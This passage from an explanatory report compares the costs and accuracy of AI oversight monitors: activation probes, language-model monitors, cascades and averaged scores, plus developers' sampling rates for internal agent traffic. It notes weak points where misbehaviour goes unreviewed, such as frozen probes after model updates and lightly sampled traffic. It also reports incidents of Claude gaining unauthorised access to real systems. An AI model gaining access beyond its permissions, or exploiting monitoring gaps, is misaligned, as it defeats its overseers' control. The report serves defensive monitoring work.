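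| 1,000,000 checks, 52 updates | 2,601,000 | 1,520,000 |

High volume favours the probe and frequent updates favour the general monitor, so what matters is the number of checks between updates. The probe is cheaper when that number exceeds its extra cost per update divided by its saving per check:

40,000 / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 40,040

The first situation has 2.5 million checks per update and the second has about 19,000.

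The labelling cost is the most doubtful of these figures. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same labelled transcripts to fit probes for nine models, and Duan repaired stale probes without new labels. If reusing labels cut the probe's extra cost per update to 1,000 units, the probe would be cheaper after only about 1,000 checks. Validation is harder to avoid than labelling with either kind of monitor. Gao's formula requires 299 good cases for a 1% false-alarm limit, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 25 hours.

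Human review can cost more than everything else. If reviewing an alarm costs 50 units, a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000,000 good actions produces 10,000 false alarms, which cost 500,000 units to review. Running the probe on the same actions costs 1,000 units. Slightly reducing false alarms may therefore save more than switching to a much cheaper monitor.

### The price of a check

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured one of the largest differences in compute between probes and language-model monitors. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the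 best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't finetune the language models on the same examples, so the results show that a probe can adapt with few labelled examples, but not that it adapts better than a language model would.

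In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no added computation. Finetuning only the monitored model's final layer produced a detector that beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, includes a calculation that shows why probes are so cheap. A linear probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each needs about

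2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their Gemini probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language models. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the cheaper Flash Lite.

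These comparisons all leave out the cost of obtaining the activations. That is reasonable while the monitored model is running, but an offline monitor reads transcripts later, so someone would have to store the activations or run the model over the text again. Either could cost more than running a small text monitor. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes for every token and layer, while the token's text takes only a few bytes. An operator can save the probe's scores instead, but can't apply a new probe to them later.

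Storage also affects how developers build probes. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping activations on disk during development, because this makes trying new designs much faster. Cunningham and colleagues generate activations afresh during training. Their probes read every layer instead of one, so storing the activations would take many times more space.

The compute a text check needs depends on how much the monitor has to read. The Qwen agent in BashArena averages about 78 steps per run. If a monitor reread the whole transcript after every step of a 78-step run, and all steps were equally long, it would process 78 × 79 / 2 = 3,081 steps of text, about 40 times as much as reading the run once. Caching avoids most of this repetition by saving the computations for text the monitor has already read. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a classifier that follows a response while the model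 is still writing. An attention probe avoids the repetition more simply, because it can update its score with each new token without going back over the earlier ones, as Kramár and colleagues show.

### Screening with a probe first

In a cascade, a cheap monitor scores everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first monitor costs c₁ per check, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of N cases, the running cost is

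N × (c₁ + q × c₂)

If a probe scores 1,000,000 actions at 0.001 units each and 2% of them are passed on to a language model at 1 unit each, the probe costs 1,000 units and the language model 20,000, for a total of 21,000. Running the language model on every action would cost 1,000,000 units.

Using the probe as a filter saves money but reduces recall. If the probe forwards 95% of the bad cases and the language model catches 90% of those, the combined system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. A more capable language model could not recover the 5% that the probe missed, because it never receives them. For the same 21,000 units, the language model could instead read a random 2.1% of all actions, but it would then catch only about 1.9% of the bad ones.

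The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm at that stage leads to one more check instead of taking up a reviewer's time. Cunningham and colleagues used this approach to reduce the cost of classifiers that block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table compares four versions, with costs scaled so that the oldest version is 100.

| System | Computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
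|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A newer classifier and more efficient software account for much of the drop from 150 to 27.8. The next drop comes mainly from the probe. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of exchanges. The average exchange therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute of a full check, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which brings the average down to roughly 0.055 of a full check, about an eighth as much.

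Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. The first generation added 23.7%.

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The exact saving is also uncertain because the paper gives the share passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

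They choose the thresholds by starting with Flash judging every prompt, then reassigning prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range. At each stage, they take prompts from whichever end adds less error per Flash call saved. Some of these steps reduce the error because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash therefore makes the cascade less accurate as well as more expensive.

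A cascade whose first stage is a probe still depends on the monitored model, and an update to that model can lower the cascade's recall without raising its cost. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a frozen probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%. If a second-stage language model caught 90% of the misbehaviour passed to it, the whole cascade's recall would fall from about 67% to 33%. The language model would also have fewer cases to read, so the cost might fall. An increase in the share of cases passed on is easier to notice because it raises the cost. In the earlier example, an increase from 2% to 15% would raise the cost from 21,000 to 151,000 units.

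### Averaging the two scores

A basic cascade uses the probe's score only to decide which cases the language model reads. Averaging the two scores also lets the probe influence the final decision. Running both monitors on everything costs slightly more than the language model alone, but an operator can average only the cases that the probe passes on. Cunningham and colleagues do this with a weighted average:

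z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a monitor's score before it passes through σ.

The benefit depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. Suppose that each has an AUROC of 0.92 and normally distributed scores, as in the earlier two-cloud example. If ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' scores among cases of the same kind, averaging increases d, the distance between good and bad cases in standard deviations, to

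d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

The average scores of good and bad cases stay equally far apart, while errors that the monitors don't share partly cancel.

| Correlation between monitors | AUROC of the average | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 69% |

Two independent monitors of the same quality catch almost twice as many bad cases as one at this strict threshold, but two monitors that always agree are no better than one.

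Correlated errors also matter in a basic cascade, mostly because they can increase false alarms. In the earlier example, the probe passes about 20,000 harmless actions to the language model. If the language model wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent of the probe's, reviewers get about 200 false alarms. If both monitors tend to flag the same harmless actions, reviewers could get up to 10,000. Shared misses do less damage, because even if the language model would also have missed every bad case that the probe misses, the cascade catches 90%, as much as the language model would alone.

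Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, and cost less. They chose the weights on the test data, which may have exaggerated the gain a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result by averaging the outputs of a probe and a small finetuned language model, Gemma-3-1B. Gemma alone did worse than the probe, but the combination beat both. Adding the probe to their strongest language model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did not improve its accuracy. Neither study tested misbehaving agents, so it remains uncertain how much the errors of probes and text monitors overlap in that setting.

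McKenzie and colleagues escalated the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, assuming the probe was least sure about these. This made sense because half of their test cases were high-stakes. If only one action in 10,000 is bad, the median case is almost certainly harmless and the suspicious ones are near the top. An operator looking for rare misbehaviour should therefore escalate the highest-scoring cases.

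They also describe a method by Hua and colleagues (2025) for combining monitors within a fixed budget. It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about how to catch the most bad cases at a given false-positive rate. The best rule flags the cases with the highest ratio

Pr(scores | bad) / Pr(scores | good)

For independent monitors, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. This is one reason to add scores on a logarithmic scale, as Cunningham and colleagues do. If the monitors are correlated, simply adding the scores counts some evidence twice.

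### One broad monitor or many narrow ones?

Builders of general monitors sometimes argue that one broad prompt is cheaper than a separate prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, because it needs only one call per transcript. Checking 1 million transcripts for ten kinds of misbehaviour would take 10 million calls with separate prompts and 1 million with one broad prompt. Separate prompts also produce more false alarms. If each of ten monitors has a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.6% of harmless transcripts.

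A broad monitor may be less accurate on any one kind of misbehaviour, but it can be useful as the first stage of a cascade. If it sent 2% of transcripts to all ten specialised prompts, the total would be 1.2 million units.

The argument is much weaker for probes, because ten probes that read the same activations would use only 10,000 units for the same million transcripts. Most of the work is in building them, since each kind of misbehaviour may need its own labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers have to decide in advance what to look for and could overlook an important risk. Running a broad text monitor after the probes would give some protection against this, but only if it also reads some transcripts that no probe flagged.

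### What developers run on their own agents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews agents' work afterwards from controls that block actions. Two language models reviewed internal traffic at different rates, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
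| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6, outputs only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, outputs only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, prompts and outputs | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompts and outputs | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, prompts and outputs | 0.02%, not consistently |

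About half of the tokens from agent software reached the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. A second stage filtered out false positives and left about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. Like a cascade, this arrangement concentrates spending where it seems most useful. But it first selects by type of traffic, so a suspicious action in a lightly sampled category is no more likely to be reviewed than a harmless one. The rates may be out of date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's monitoring later in August.

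OpenAI's layered system, which starts with classifiers that read a model's internals, is closer to the cascades in the research papers.

A cascade can start with a filter other than a probe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

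A search for web addresses takes little compute and works on any model's transcripts, but the developer has to know what sign to look for. Anthropic's earlier search missed the fourth incident because it covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude might have had internet access, and the relevant transcripts weren't among them.

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many get through later filtering to a human reviewer. The later stages could miss many of them. If monitors flag 90% of attacks, a filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive, the whole process catches only 65%. Attacks in unmonitored traffic lower the figure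 further.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish the share of traffic they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.
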